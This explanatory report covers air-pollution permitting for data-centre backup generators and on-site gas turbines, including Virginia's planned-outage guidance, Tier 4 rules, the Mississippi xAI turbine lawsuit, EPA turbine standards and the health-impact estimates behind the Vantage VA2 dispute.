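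Scheduled outages are becoming more important. Utilities plan more than 100 transmission line upgrades in Virginia to bring power to data centres, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. Crews often have to cut the old line before they can connect the new one.

DEQ had tried once before to relax its limits, proposing a variance in 2023 that would have let data-centre generators run when PJM issued certain alerts. Residents objected, and DEQ limited the proposal to Loudoun County and allowed more time for comments, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Update on DEQ’s air quality variance for data centers* (2023). The council is a land-conservation group that has led much of the local opposition to data centres.

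#### The draft guidance

On 30 September 2025 Mike Dowd, who heads DEQ's air division, sent the agency's director a memo proposing a new reading of the definition. The agency published it for comment in November as guidance document APG-578. Under the proposed reading, a planned outage could count as sudden and unforeseeable if the utility gave the data centre 14 days' notice or less. The 14-day limit applies to the notice, not to the length of the outage.

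Trinity Consultants' *VDEQ Proposes Guidance Document Clarifying When Emergency Generators Are Allowed to Operate* (2025) describes the paperwork the draft required. Within 24 hours of hearing about the outage, the data centre had to send DEQ the utility's notice, a justification and a plan of which generators would run and for how long. It had to report generator hours and fuel use daily if the outage lasted more than a day, and again within five business days of the power's return. All existing permit limits still applied, and DEQ would judge each case on its circumstances.

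Zaragoza (2026), in *State Proposals to Address Diesel Generators Use by Data Centers*, told the Fairfax County board that a site with more than 14 days' notice would have to bring in Tier 4 or portable engines instead. The 14-day threshold is thus a rough estimate of how long it takes to arrange a cleaner alternative.

#### The objections

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, supported the change because its members need continuous power. DEQ told Inside Climate News that interested parties had asked for the guidance and that each data centre would still have to meet its emission limits.

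The Piedmont Environmental Council opposed looser rules in *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality Should Not Loosen Rules* (2025), warning that planned outages could last days or weeks. It also complained that nobody had ever modelled the combined effect of the thousands of generators that DEQ had approved site by site, many of them near schools and homes in eastern Loudoun and Prince William counties. Patrick Fanning, a lawyer at the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, also objected, saying that planned outages are meant to be planned for.

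The Southern Environmental Law Center objected on procedural grounds. Its lawyer Tyler Demetriou said DEQ was trying to "shoehorn" planned outages into a definition they do not fit. He said DEQ can change the definition, but only by amending the regulation, with full notice and comment.

#### What DEQ adopted

According to Virginia DEQ's *Sudden and Reasonably Unforeseeable Events in the Context of Planned Electric Outages* (2026), the guidance received 411 comments on the state's website and took effect on 3 January 2026. That was two weeks before Governor Glenn Youngkin left office. Blue Virginia (2026), a political blog that opposed the change, put the total at more than 500 comments including emails, and said only a handful were in favour. Environmental groups had asked for a longer comment period and expected the next governor, Abigail Spanberger, to inherit the decision. In March, Fairfax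 County's environmental advisers were still commenting on the guidance as a draft, but DEQ listed it among its current guidance in September 2026.

The law center seems to have the better legal argument. An agency can use guidance to interpret a regulation but not to rewrite it. DEQ has good grounds for saying that the data centre does not control when the utility shuts a line. But the regulation also requires the event to be sudden and reasonably unforeseeable, and an outage that the utility announced 13 days earlier does not seem to fit that description.

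A law from the same year makes DEQ's reading harder to defend. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 344* (2025) allowed generators that the military certifies as essential to national defence to run for up to 50 hours a year for "nonemergency purposes, including planned outages", to match the federal rules. Legislators classed planned outages as non-emergencies and ordered a change to the regulations to let some generators run through them. DEQ could reply that the act covers only a few generators and does not define an emergency for the rest.

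DEQ's guidance lacks the force of regulation, so a court could disagree with the agency's reading, and a new director could drop the guidance without the full procedure for changing a regulation. An operator who relies on it is relying mostly on DEQ not to take enforcement action.

### Tier 4 for new generators

On 29 December 2025, five days before the looser guidance took effect, DEQ began work on a stricter version of APG-576, the 2012 document that contains its standard permit terms for diesel generators, according to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia DEQ Initiate the Process to Revise Presumptive BACT* (2026). BACT stands for best available control technology.

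The revised version took effect on 9 April 2026. For data-centre applications it receives from 1 July, Virginia DEQ presumes that the best available control combines selective catalytic reduction (which injects urea or ammonia to break down NOx), an oxidation catalyst for carbon monoxide, and a filter for soot. The agency says it based the change on its recent experience with permits and compliance. The old presumption still applies to generators at hospitals, factories and other sites.

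DEQ was already moving toward Tier 4 generators in January 2025. Data centres usually install two more generators than they need, and DEQ suggested requiring Tier 4 for the needed ones and Tier 2 for the two spares, which would run only in emergencies. Under the 2026 rules, a new site can't count on saving money with Tier 2 spares.

#### House Bill 507

The legislature turned the presumption into a requirement. The bill began as something far more ambitious. As John McAuliff, a Democrat from Fauquier, and three colleagues introduced it in January, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 507* (2026) would have:

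- restricted backup generators to emergencies and to 500 hours a year;
- required data centres to use batteries for the first two hours of an emergency from July 2027;
- required DEQ to tell owners of property within a quarter of a mile when generators ran for more than four hours;
- made operators file monthly monitoring reports, which DEQ would publish;
- put air monitors near large clusters of generators, and had the state assess their combined effect on health.

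Legislators removed all of this, and News From The States reported the loss of the battery and notification rules while the bill was still in the legislature. The remaining rule, in the Code of Virginia's *Permits for data centers; emission limits for certain engine-generator sets* (2026), covers data-centre applications submitted from 1 July 2026. DEQ may not issue a permit, including an approval under a general permit, unless the emission limit for each generator is at least as strict as the level a "Tier 4 equivalent" achieves. DEQ may set stricter limits.

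The law is binding, whereas the guidance set a presumption that applicants could argue against. The words "each gen-set" also rule out the mixed fleet that DEQ used to recommend. The definition covers any engine with a generator attached, so it appears to include gas engines. By DEQ's figures, an uncontrolled gas engine emits 3 to 6 pounds of NOx per megawatt, compared with 1.8 for Tier 4 diesel. The law defines the standard by the three kinds of equipment "or equivalent" and gives no numeric limits, so DEQ will have to set them.

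An engine can be clean enough for Virginia and still count as an emergency engine in federal law. Virginia DEQ classifies the options like this:

| Diesel generator | Virginia's class | Federal class | Running outside emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | Emergency | Emergency | Mainly testing |
| Tier 2 with a catalyst for NOx | Non-emergency | Emergency | Within the federal 100 and 50 hours |
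| Tier 4 | Non-emergency | Non-emergency | As the permit allows |

A developer who adds controls to Tier 2 engines can meet the new state law, but the federal limits on running hours still apply. A developer who buys certified Tier 4 engines can run them whenever the permit allows, including to earn money from the grid.

#### The rush before July

Developers in Virginia filed 19 applications in the spring, in time to qualify for the old standard, according to records obtained for Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law*. They filed nearly two thirds of them in the last two weeks of June. The applications cover 2.8 gigawatts of generators and up to 671 tons of NOx a year. The new standard would have cut the NOx by more than half and the carbon monoxide by 90%. Google applied on 30 June for 21 generators at the first of four possible buildings on a campus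 in Chesterfield County. If Google builds the other three, their generators will have to meet the new standard.

The old rules were probably already pushing some developers towards cleaner engines. AVAIO Digital, which has proposed the largest new project, wants 280 generators totalling 840 megawatts in Appomattox County and proposes to emit up to 96 tons of NOx. At Virginia's rate for uncontrolled Tier 2 engines, the generators would emit that much in about 13 hours at full power, so AVAIO has probably planned for NOx controls even without the new law, to stay a minor source. Oil & Gas Watch says the new standard would reduce the project's carbon monoxide and soot, and doesn't mention NOx. The law probably makes more difference to NOx at smaller sites, where a developer could fit a few dozen uncontrolled engines under the cap.

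### Reliability against exposure

Virginia's rules are now stricter for new data-centre generators than for existing ones. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council estimates that about 8,000 of the state's roughly 9,000 data-centre generators are Tier 2. The new law does not require anyone to replace them.

How much that matters depends on how often the generators run. Most operators told the state legislature's research staff that they had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting between one and five hours. The council's fears look overdone against that record, but a substation fire in the summer of 2025 left some Loudoun data centres on diesel for four or five days, according to Mike Turner, the county supervisor for the area. Planned work on the grid could last just as long, and more of it is coming.

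DEQ's reply that every site must stay within its permit is good but incomplete. The cap limits a Tier 2 site to a few days at full power a year, but it does not control when the site uses those hours or whether its neighbours use theirs in the same week, which is why the Piedmont council wanted combined modelling before any change. The state can do little about this timing in an emergency. Northern Virginia Magazine reported that when a power failure put one Vantage data centre on its generators for almost 24 hours, DEQ's director, Michael Rolband, told a resident that the agency had no authority to stop the generators.

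Batteries could cover many short outages. The Sierra Club recommended them to DEQ, and they were the main idea in the original House Bill 507. Turner says traditional systems last about four hours before recharging, which is long enough for many of the outages operators report but not for one caused by a substation fire. Bolthouse adds that batteries take up land. For long outages, the realistic choice is between dirtier engines and cleaner Tier 4 engines, which cost more. The June rush suggests developers think the extra cost is worth avoiding.

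Tier 4 generators will reduce NOx by less than the tenfold difference on paper, because data-centre generators run mostly for testing and the catalyst is less effective in short runs. In DEQ's sample testing schedule, 13 of the 33 hours are weekly runs of 15 minutes. Cleaner engines may also run more, and DEQ instructs staff in its guidelines to consider whether extra hours cancel out the lower hourly emissions. At Virginia's emission rates, a Tier 4 generator that earns money from the grid for 330 hours a year emits as much NOx as a Tier 2 generator that runs for 33 hours.

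## When do on-site gas turbines need a permit?

A data centre that runs its own gas turbines for everyday power almost always needs an air permit first. Turbines that supply main power can't qualify as emergency units, and a few without catalysts emit enough to pass the 250-ton threshold for major review. xAI has nevertheless run dozens of turbines around Memphis since 2024 without permits. Mississippi's regulator accepted that the company didn't need permits because the turbines were on trailers and would not stay long.

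A federal judge rejected that reading on 30 October 2026, in a lawsuit that was still undecided at the start of December.

### The nonroad exemption

The Clean Air Act regulates stationary sources, such as factories and power plants, separately from mobile sources, such as cars and building machinery. Owners of stationary sources get permits. For mobile sources, the law mostly regulates manufacturers, who must build engines that meet federal limits.

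A "nonroad engine" is a kind of mobile source. The category includes bulldozers, lawnmowers and portable equipment such as a generator that a building crew tows from job to job. The law doesn't require construction permits for these engines, because the crew would otherwise have to apply for one at every stop. Nonroad engines also don't count towards a site's potential to emit. A developer whose turbines qualify as nonroad engines therefore avoids permits for them and may also keep the rest of the site below the threshold for major review.

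Federal regulations set three main conditions for a portable engine:

- Somebody must be able to move it. Wheels, skids or a trailer are evidence of that.
- It must not stay in one place for more than 12 months in a row. If another engine replaces it and does the same job, the time of both engines counts.
- It must not be subject to the federal emission standards for new stationary equipment, which the EPA writes under section 111 of the Act.

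A turbine on a trailer can meet the condition about moving, and it can meet the 12-month limit if the owner removes it in time. The obstacle is section 111, under which the EPA has had a standard for gas turbines for decades. The standard covers only "stationary" turbines. The EPA considers a turbine stationary if it is not self-propelled or intended to be propelled "while performing its function", and allows that it "may, however, be mounted on a vehicle for portability". Under this definition, every turbine that generates electricity for a data centre is stationary, including those on trailers.

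The standard applies to turbines that burn at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate a little under one megawatt of electricity. The smallest turbines in the xAI case are 13 megawatts.

Despite the dispute over turbines, a trailer-mounted diesel or gas piston generator can still qualify as a nonroad engine for up to 12 months, because the federal standard for stationary engines excludes nonroad engines.

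Opponents of the exemption often argue that the turbines are too large to qualify. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told Mississippi Today, in a report carried by DeSoto County News, that the exception usually covers "something you might tow behind a car". That fairly describes how people normally use the category, but the definition has no upper limit on size. The argument from section 111 is much stronger. It also matters in practice because the EPA has not regulated turbines as nonroad engines, so a turbine that counted as one would have to meet neither the stationary standard nor a nonroad one.

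### Memphis

The Southern Environmental Law Center counted at least 35 turbines that had run without permits at Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data centre, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). On 2 July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department, the local air agency, issued a permit for 15 turbines and published a companion document called the "Nonroad Engine Decision", according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki that lists records of the dispute. The county's air board dismissed an appeal in December 2025.

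The county classed the site as a minor source. Residents said it was a major source because its turbines would emit at least 900 tons of NOx a year, more than three times the threshold, according to *Permit for xAI’s data center blatantly violates Clean Air Act, NAACP says*, a repost of a news report.

The county and the residents may be assuming different pollution controls. The county's permit requires selective catalytic reduction, and the EPA has reported that such systems are often designed to remove more than 90% of NOx. If the residents' figure of 900 tons is for turbines without catalysts, the same turbines with catalysts would emit about 90 tons. The county could then call the permitted turbines a minor source, as long as it did not also count the turbines that had run there without permits.

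### Southaven

xAI's Southaven plant is about a mile from the data centre it powers, Colossus 2. On 25 July 2025 the company told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about its plans. Four days later MDEQ answered in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt. They were "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because each would be there for less than 12 months.

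xAI installed the first three turbines on 1 August. By November, 18 were supplying the data centre, and the company planned to have nine more on site by 18 December.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) lists the first 27 turbines as follows.

| Model | Number | Capacity of each | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-130 | 14 | 13 MW | 182 MW |
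| TM2500 | 12 | 22 or 25 MW | 288 MW |
| M35 | 1 | 25 MW | 25 MW |
| All | 27 | | 495 MW |

An SMT-130 turbine is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The M35 weighs twice that. The turbines stand on concrete pads, and xAI has connected them to gas lines, water lines and transformers. Crews could disconnect them and haul them away, but that would take much longer than towing a generator off a building site.

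Only the SMT-130s have catalytic controls. The larger turbines inject water, which lowers the flame temperature and so reduces NOx, but much less than a catalyst does.

#### From 18 turbines to 69

An exemption for each turbine doesn't limit the number of turbines. xAI had 33 in Southaven by mid-April 2026, 46 in May and 69 in July. In May, MDEQ said the company didn't have to notify it before adding more (Rozier 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). Asked whether there was any upper limit, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation".

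Under a major permit, adding 40 tons of NOx a year would normally have triggered a new review. The six turbines xAI added between early March and mid-April raised the plant's potential emissions by 775 tons.

MDEQ has also allowed 13 of xAI's turbines to run past their original 12 months, three of them by as much as five months. The extension is part of an order, agreed with xAI and announced on 30 July 2026, to retire all 69 turbines. Retirements were to begin on 18 August, and the last turbines must stop by 14 July 2027. The order attributes the extension to supply-chain delays to the permanent turbines. In 2025 MDEQ had told xAI that the exemption was "contingent" on the turbines being mobile and temporary, and it declined to explain the change to Rozier.

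MDEQ seems to count the 12 months separately for each turbine, starting when it arrives. Under that method, the site will have had unpermitted turbines for almost two years, though most of them will have stayed within the limit. The federal rule on replacement engines is meant to prevent this sort of rotation. xAI could answer that the later turbines were additions, not replacements, which is true of most of them so far.

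#### The permanent plant

On 22 August 2025, while the trailers were arriving, MZX Tech applied for a permit for a different set of turbines at the same address. It revised the application in January 2026, and MDEQ issued the permit in March, less than seven months after the first application. It is a major permit under the Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme and covers 41 turbines, which xAI describes as a 1.2-gigawatt plant. The Southern Environmental Law Center has appealed the permit, arguing that it relies on flawed modelling by xAI (SELC, 2026).

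MDEQ has thus treated 41 turbines as a major source and 69 others on the same land as not a stationary source. The wait for the permit was not especially long, but xAI had 18 turbines generating power by November, four months before the permit came. Based on Thomas's estimate of revenue per megawatt, starting that early was worth a lot.

### How much NOx?

News reports give totals for Southaven ranging from about 1,700 tons of NOx a year to more than 5,000, because they count different numbers of turbines.

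| Turbines counted | Number | Potential NOx, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, December 2025 to March 2026 | 27 | 1,733 |
| Temporary, mid-April 2026 | 33 | 2,508 |
| Temporary, probably late spring or summer 2026 | Probably 50 to 70 | Over 5,000 |
| Permanent, permitted in March 2026 | 41 | About 425 |

The two lowest totals for the temporary turbines come from the NAACP's engineering expert. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, in Tom's Hardware, gives the largest, along with a figure of 47 tons of formaldehyde. Both figures fit a larger fleet. The six turbines that xAI added in the spring would emit about 129 tons each, and another 20 like them would bring the fleet to around 53 turbines and the total past 5,000 tons. xAI's fleet passed that size between May and July. The NAACP estimated 19 tons of formaldehyde for 27 turbines, and at that rate 47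 tons would take about 67 turbines.

All of these are estimates of potential to emit, which for a plant with no permit is based on every turbine running all year. Actual emissions are probably lower, because some turbines arrived late in the period, some are due to leave before a year is up, and thermal images from 31 October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 then on site in use. Nobody outside the company can say how much lower, because no permit requires it to monitor and report its stack emissions.

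Even at half the estimate, the 27 turbines would have emitted more NOx than any other industrial source in the 11 counties around Memphis. The next largest source emitted 743 tons in its most recent reporting year.

The 27 temporary turbines could emit 3.5 tons of NOx a year for each megawatt of capacity, while the permitted permanent plant could emit about 0.35. A permit with catalytic controls therefore cuts the pollution per megawatt by about 90%, about the same reduction as moving from Tier 2 to Tier 4 diesel generators. The remaining 425 tons a year still matter to the neighbours. MZX Tech's own modelling found that pollution from the permanent plant would exceed the "significant impact levels" that agencies use to screen projects as far as 20 kilometres from the stacks. Exceeding these levels leads to a fuller analysis but does not by itself mean that the air would break a national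 standard.

### The ruling of 30 October 2026

xAI asked the federal court in northern Mississippi to dismiss the NAACP's suit, on the grounds that its turbines were mobile sources, that the NAACP had no right to sue and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional. Judge Debra M. Brown rejected all three arguments. On the permit question she held that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP", the state plan that the EPA has approved.

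Mississippi's plan exempts mobile sources from construction permits but doesn't define them. The NAACP used the definition in federal regulations, under which a mobile source is a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines aren't vehicles, because they carry nothing and can't drive themselves. They aren't nonroad engines either, because the section 111 standard covers them. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the judge also relied on federal rules, which Mississippi's plan adopts.

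The remaining issue was MDEQ's letter. xAI had asked the regulator before installing anything and acted on its written answer. Governor Tate Reeves also defended the agency's view in a letter, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*, a repost of a news report from June. The judge accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but held that the position did not bind the court. This seems right, because an approved state plan is enforceable as federal law and a state agency can't waive part of it by letter. MDEQ's letter may help xAI more when the court considers penalties, because it is evidence that the company tried to find out what the law required.

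The NAACP also disputes the "temporary" half of the exemption. Mississippi's permit rule lists fifteen exemptions, including recreational heaters and equipment for preparing food for sale, and none depends on how long a source will stay. For facilities that will be at a site "only temporarily", the state's rules expressly allow the Permit Board to issue a permit that covers the whole state or several places, so the limits still apply when the equipment moves. MDEQ could therefore have lawfully let xAI use trailers under a permit with emission limits.

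The ruling let the case go forward but did not decide whether xAI broke the law. Other federal judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it, and a higher court could reverse it. The ruling also did not order xAI to turn anything off. The NAACP asked for such an order in May, and the court set a hearing for 24 August but then postponed it, according to the investor news feed Webull. As far as the published record shows, the temporary turbines are still on MDEQ's retirement schedule, and most are due to stop by April 2027.

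The reasoning matters more than the outcome for developers in other states, because xAI's argument failed because of a federal definition, which is the same in every state. A state that exempts "mobile sources" without defining them, as Mississippi does, would have trouble reaching a different conclusion about turbines of this size.

### The EPA's turbine standards of January 2026

On 15 January 2026, the EPA published a new section 111 standard for turbines built, modified or reconstructed after 13 December 2024. Some accounts said it had ended xAI's exemption. Jacobs, in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*, described it as closing a loophole. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP in the case, said in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* that the EPA had "confirmed" that large turbines need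 permits. Other commentators concluded that the standard's new category for temporary turbines had made trailer-mounted turbines easier to use.

Both readings have some basis, because the rule deals with emission limits and also explains which turbines those limits cover.

#### What the rule changed on emissions

The EPA sorts turbines by the heat in the fuel they can burn each hour. Small turbines burn up to 50 million British thermal units, or about 5 megawatts of electricity. Medium ones burn up to 850 million, or roughly 90 to 100 megawatts, and large ones burn more. Within these classes, the emission limits also depend on how heavily the owner uses the turbine and, for some large ones, on its efficiency.

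The EPA based its NOx limit on catalytic controls only for new large turbines that run much of the year. Every turbine in the first Southaven fleet would count as medium, so the federal standard alone would not require catalysts on the kind of turbine that data-centre developers have been able to get quickly. That requirement comes from New Source Review, so avoiding its permit matters much more than avoiding the federal standard.

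The rule's emissions limit for temporary turbines, which stay on site for less than 24 months, is looser than the limit many permanent turbines must meet. A developer using temporary turbines while waiting for a grid connection can now meet the federal standard with cheaper equipment.

#### What it left alone

Turbines in the temporary category are still stationary sources, so New Source Review applies to them as usual and the category does not exempt them from permits. The category would make little sense if trailer-mounted turbines became nonroad engines whenever they stayed less than 12 months, because it would then cover only turbines that stayed for one to two years.

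The EPA kept the older turbine standard's definition of "stationary", including its wording on turbines mounted on vehicles. It also wrote in the preamble that it had historically regulated portable turbines "as stationary sources" and not as nonroad engines. The rule therefore did not change the permit requirements, since the EPA's position was already in its regulations when xAI's first trailers reached Memphis. If regulators there and in Mississippi had applied the older text, the turbines would have needed permits from the start.

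Earthjustice's word "confirmed" is therefore more accurate than saying that a loophole closed. The difference matters in court because a company has a stronger objection to penalties under a rule that changed in January 2026 than under a definition that was already in force when it bought the turbines.

The EPA also plans to define mobile turbines in a separate rule, which could restore some version of the exemption, perhaps for smaller units or shorter stays. The rule would have to address the lack of nonroad emission standards for turbines. Until the EPA finishes it, the January definition applies.

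#### The petitions

Four groups of petitioners asked the EPA to reconsider the standards, and the agency ruled on the last two petitions in a notice dated 4 December 2026. According to Headwaters Wire's *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (2026), an AI-assisted report on the notice, the EPA denied a petition from a coalition including the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council "in nearly all respects". One of the coalition's objections was that the EPA didn't put a value on the health effects of the expected changes in emissions. The agency denied a related petition from the Institute for Policy Integrity in full.

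The EPA agreed to look again at three points:

- a NOx limit for large, efficient turbines that owners modify or rebuild and run only part of the time;
- the alternative limits that measure NOx against a turbine's output;
- an exemption from permitting for certain sources that are not major.

It will address these three issues in a new proposal, and the existing text stays in force in the meantime. None of them involves the definition of a stationary turbine or the 24-month category. The permitting exemption could matter to a small plant, but a site like Southaven is far too big to benefit. Opponents have 60 days from publication to challenge the denials in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so litigation could still change the standards in 2027.

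### Off-grid plants and the Acid Rain Program

In guidance dated 16 July 2026, the EPA told a developer that a separate set of requirements, the Acid Rain Program, generally would not apply to a planned 500-megawatt gas plant that would supply only the private data centre next door. The program, which Congress created in 1990, requires power plants to hold an extra permit, monitor and report their emissions, and hold an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit.

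The EPA reasons that the program covers facilities that sell electricity or have to report to the Department of Energy as generating units. An "islanded" plant, which has no connection to the public grid, does neither. In its announcement, EPA (2026) said the guidance would give developers more flexibility over where and how quickly they build.

The Acid Rain Program's allowances matter little for gas plants, because pipeline gas contains very little sulphur. Neighbours might notice the loss of emissions data, however. The lawyer Marina Thomas notes in *EPA Clarifies Acid Rain Program Applicability for Islanded Power Generation Facilities* that qualifying plants may avoid the program's monitoring, record-keeping and reporting. An off-grid gas plant may then have to measure and disclose less than a grid plant of the same size with the same exhaust, unless its air permit imposes similar requirements.

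The guidance does not affect New Source Review or any other Clean Air Act program, and it is not a final decision about any particular plant. A 500-megawatt gas plant still needs a construction permit whether or not it is connected to the grid. The EPA also warned that a plant that connects later may then come under the program the guidance covers. Many developers describe on-site gas as a bridge until the utility can serve them. If they keep the turbines as backup after connecting to the grid, they may have to install the monitoring then.

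## How much harm does the pollution do?

Researchers estimate that pollution causes about four deaths a year around one gas-powered site, and that pollution linked to all US data centres causes about 430 a year. Power plants that supply the grid cause most of the national deaths, rather than equipment at the data centres.

People who quote these estimates often confuse the emissions a permit allows with a site's actual emissions, or confuse emissions with their effect on health. That effect depends on how much the emissions change the air people breathe, so a ton of soot does more harm near a city than in a desert.

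### Permitted and actual emissions

Backup generators at data centres in Northern Virginia emit a small fraction of what their permits allow. *Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Pitt, Suen and Plisko, 2026) uses state records to map generator emissions from more than 100 data centres. The sites emitted about 4% to 7% of their permitted totals, though some emitted 30% or more, according to VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions*, an article from the researchers' university. Between 2015 and 2023, the generators' NOx emissions rose by 111% and their particle emissions by 139%.

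Data centres produced 11% of the NOx from the region's stationary sources. If they all emitted as much as their permits allow, they would produce 74% of the NOx from stationary sources and a third of the NOx from all sources, including traffic. From those figures, their present share of NOx from all sources works out to about 2%. Pitt does not expect every site to reach its limit, and told News From The States that the permitted total gives "a sense of what is currently allowed".

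*VA DEQ* (Main, 2026), a reposted newspaper column, describes university research as finding that data centres produce a "very small but growing percentage" of the region's most harmful emissions. The research used Virginia DEQ's data, and the column's headline wrongly credits the finding to DEQ. DEQ's own monitoring project has made no such finding.

The university's maps show emissions near each neighbourhood, not measurements of the air there. Emissions near some clusters of data centres are higher than in neighbourhoods near the Possum Point power station. They tend to be higher where incomes and education levels are lower, but the researchers found no such link with race. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* uses a cruder method, counting about 4 million people within a mile of 550 permitted data centres. These people breathe dirtier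 air than most Americans, but data centres are often near motorways and industry, so this doesn't show that the pollution comes from the data centres.

The gap between permitted and actual emissions is much smaller at a site that makes its own power. The eight gas turbines at Vantage's VA2 data centre in Loudoun County ran for 68% of possible hours in 2025, and Virginia DEQ puts the site's PM2.5 emissions at 69% of the permit limit.

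### How researchers get from tons to deaths

Researchers start with the tons of pollution emitted in a year. An air model then calculates where the wind carries the pollution and how much of the gas in it turns into fine particles (PM2.5) on the way. The result is a rise in average PM2.5 for each county or neighbourhood, usually a small fraction of a microgram per cubic metre of air.

A dose-response function then converts the rise into deaths. Epidemiologists derive it by following large groups of people for years and comparing death rates at different pollution levels. In Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, the function amounts to this:

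extra deaths a year = people × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × rise in PM2.5))

Here β is the strength of the effect. COBRA, an EPA screening tool, uses 0.00639 for its low estimate and 0.01133 for its high one, according to *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Suppose PM2.5 rises by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre among a million adults, of whom 10,000 would normally die in a year. The formula gives 6 to 11 extra deaths that year.

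The last step is to assign a dollar value to each death. Muller uses about $10 million, a figure economists derive from how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, or how much they accept in extra wages for a slightly higher one. COBRA also includes the cost of asthma symptoms, heart attacks and other illnesses, but deaths make up most of the total.

At such small increases in pollution, the formula is almost a straight line, so halving the emissions roughly halves the estimated deaths. The formula also assumes that no level of pollution is safe, so researchers can use it to estimate deaths even where the air meets every national standard. Much of the argument in Virginia is about whether they should use it there.

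### The dispute over Vantage VA2

The Piedmont Environmental Council hired EmPower Analytics Group, a consultancy, to study VA2. Cork and Dominici's *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility* (2026) counts only the equipment on the site and assumes that it emits everything the permit allows, which is 56.5 tons of PM2.5 a year, 95 tons of NOx and smaller amounts of other gases. It estimates 3.4 to 6.5 extra deaths a year and $53–99 million in damage. Moneywise's *Live near an AI data center?* reported the upper damage figure as "almost $100 billion", a thousand times too high.

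Cork and Dominici used an air model called InMAP to map the pollution, and estimated an average rise in PM2.5 of 0.034 micrograms per cubic metre across Loudoun County and 0.137 in Sterling, the community around the site. The national standard is 9. These small increases add up to several deaths because more than 2.5 million people live in areas where the rise exceeds 0.01. The death and dollar estimates came from a separate run of COBRA, which has its own, simpler air model.

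#### DEQ's criticism

DEQ's assessment of 27 April 2026 is strongest on emissions. VA2 emitted 47% of its permitted NOx in 2025 and 69% of its permitted PM2.5. DEQ rounds this to about 50% of permitted emissions, which is too low for PM2.5, the pollutant at issue. If the study's models are right, actual emissions would cause roughly two to four deaths a year. The turbines' true PM2.5 emissions may be lower than DEQ's figure, because the 2024 stack tests did not measure particles and DEQ calculated PM2.5 from running hours and the highest hourly rate in the permit.

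DEQ also objected to the air models and prefers AERMOD, the EPA's standard model for permits. Cork and Dominici had rejected AERMOD because it doesn't simulate gases turning into particles. DEQ replied that permit reviewers add this effect separately, using results from the EPA's larger chemical models. In a recent review of another power plant, DEQ found that InMAP predicted at least five times as much PM2.5 as AERMOD at the one location where it could compare them.

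DEQ combined that factor of five with the gap in emissions and concluded that the health estimates were too high "by at least an order of magnitude". That conclusion goes further than DEQ's evidence, because the comparison covers one location near a different plant and tests InMAP, while the estimate of deaths came from COBRA. DEQ calls COBRA's air model even less accurate, but a less accurate model can give estimates that are too low as well as too high. If DEQ is right, VA2 causes well under one death a year.

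DEQ's last objection is that Northern Virginia's air is already clean enough. The Loudoun monitor's three-year average was 7.0 micrograms in 2024, and the EPA decided that year that the benefits of a standard below 9 were too uncertain to justify it. But the EPA called this a policy judgement and said that no study had found a "bright line" below which the effects disappear. DEQ also points out that Loudoun is among the healthiest counties in the state. This is weak evidence, because a few deaths a year would not change a county's ranking. DEQ concedes that it "has no expertise in this field" of health calculations.

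#### The Council's reply

The Piedmont Environmental Council answered two days later that DEQ had checked whether the site complied with the standards, while the council had studied how the permitted emissions would affect people's health. That describes the two reports fairly, since nobody at DEQ is responsible for estimating deaths.

The reply doesn't address the point about actual emissions, though, and the study's long-term totals are especially doubtful. Cork and Dominici projected 102 to 195 deaths over 30 years, but Vantage says it will shut down the turbines and connect to the grid as soon as it can. By DEQ's figures, the turbines produce 38.4 of the site's 38.9 tons of PM2.5, so after the switch most of VA2's effect on health would come from the power plants that supply it.

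The Piedmont Environmental Council also commissioned a study of 13 gas turbines planned for a data centre in Remington. The developer switched to fuel cells before the study was finished, but the Council published it anyway.

### What the sensors in Loudoun found

Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) began its own measurements in March 2026, with a grant from the EPA. Its *Data Center Air Monitoring Project* describes a plan to move seven sensors around Loudoun County's Data Center Alley and then around Prince William County. If the sensors detect raised pollution levels, DEQ will send a mobile station whose readings it can officially compare with the national standards.

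By 7 August, the sensors had found very little carbon monoxide or nitrogen dioxide, according to Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026). Average nitrogen dioxide ranged from 2.4 to 5.6 parts per billion, against an annual limit of 53.

The PM2.5 results were less clear. The sensor at Sterling Middle School averaged 11.3 micrograms per cubic metre and one at Belfort Park Drive averaged 9.3, both above the annual limit of 9. But DEQ had installed the first in June and the second in May, so fireworks around 4 July and wildfire smoke in mid-July strongly affected their averages. Compliance with the limit also depends on three years of data.

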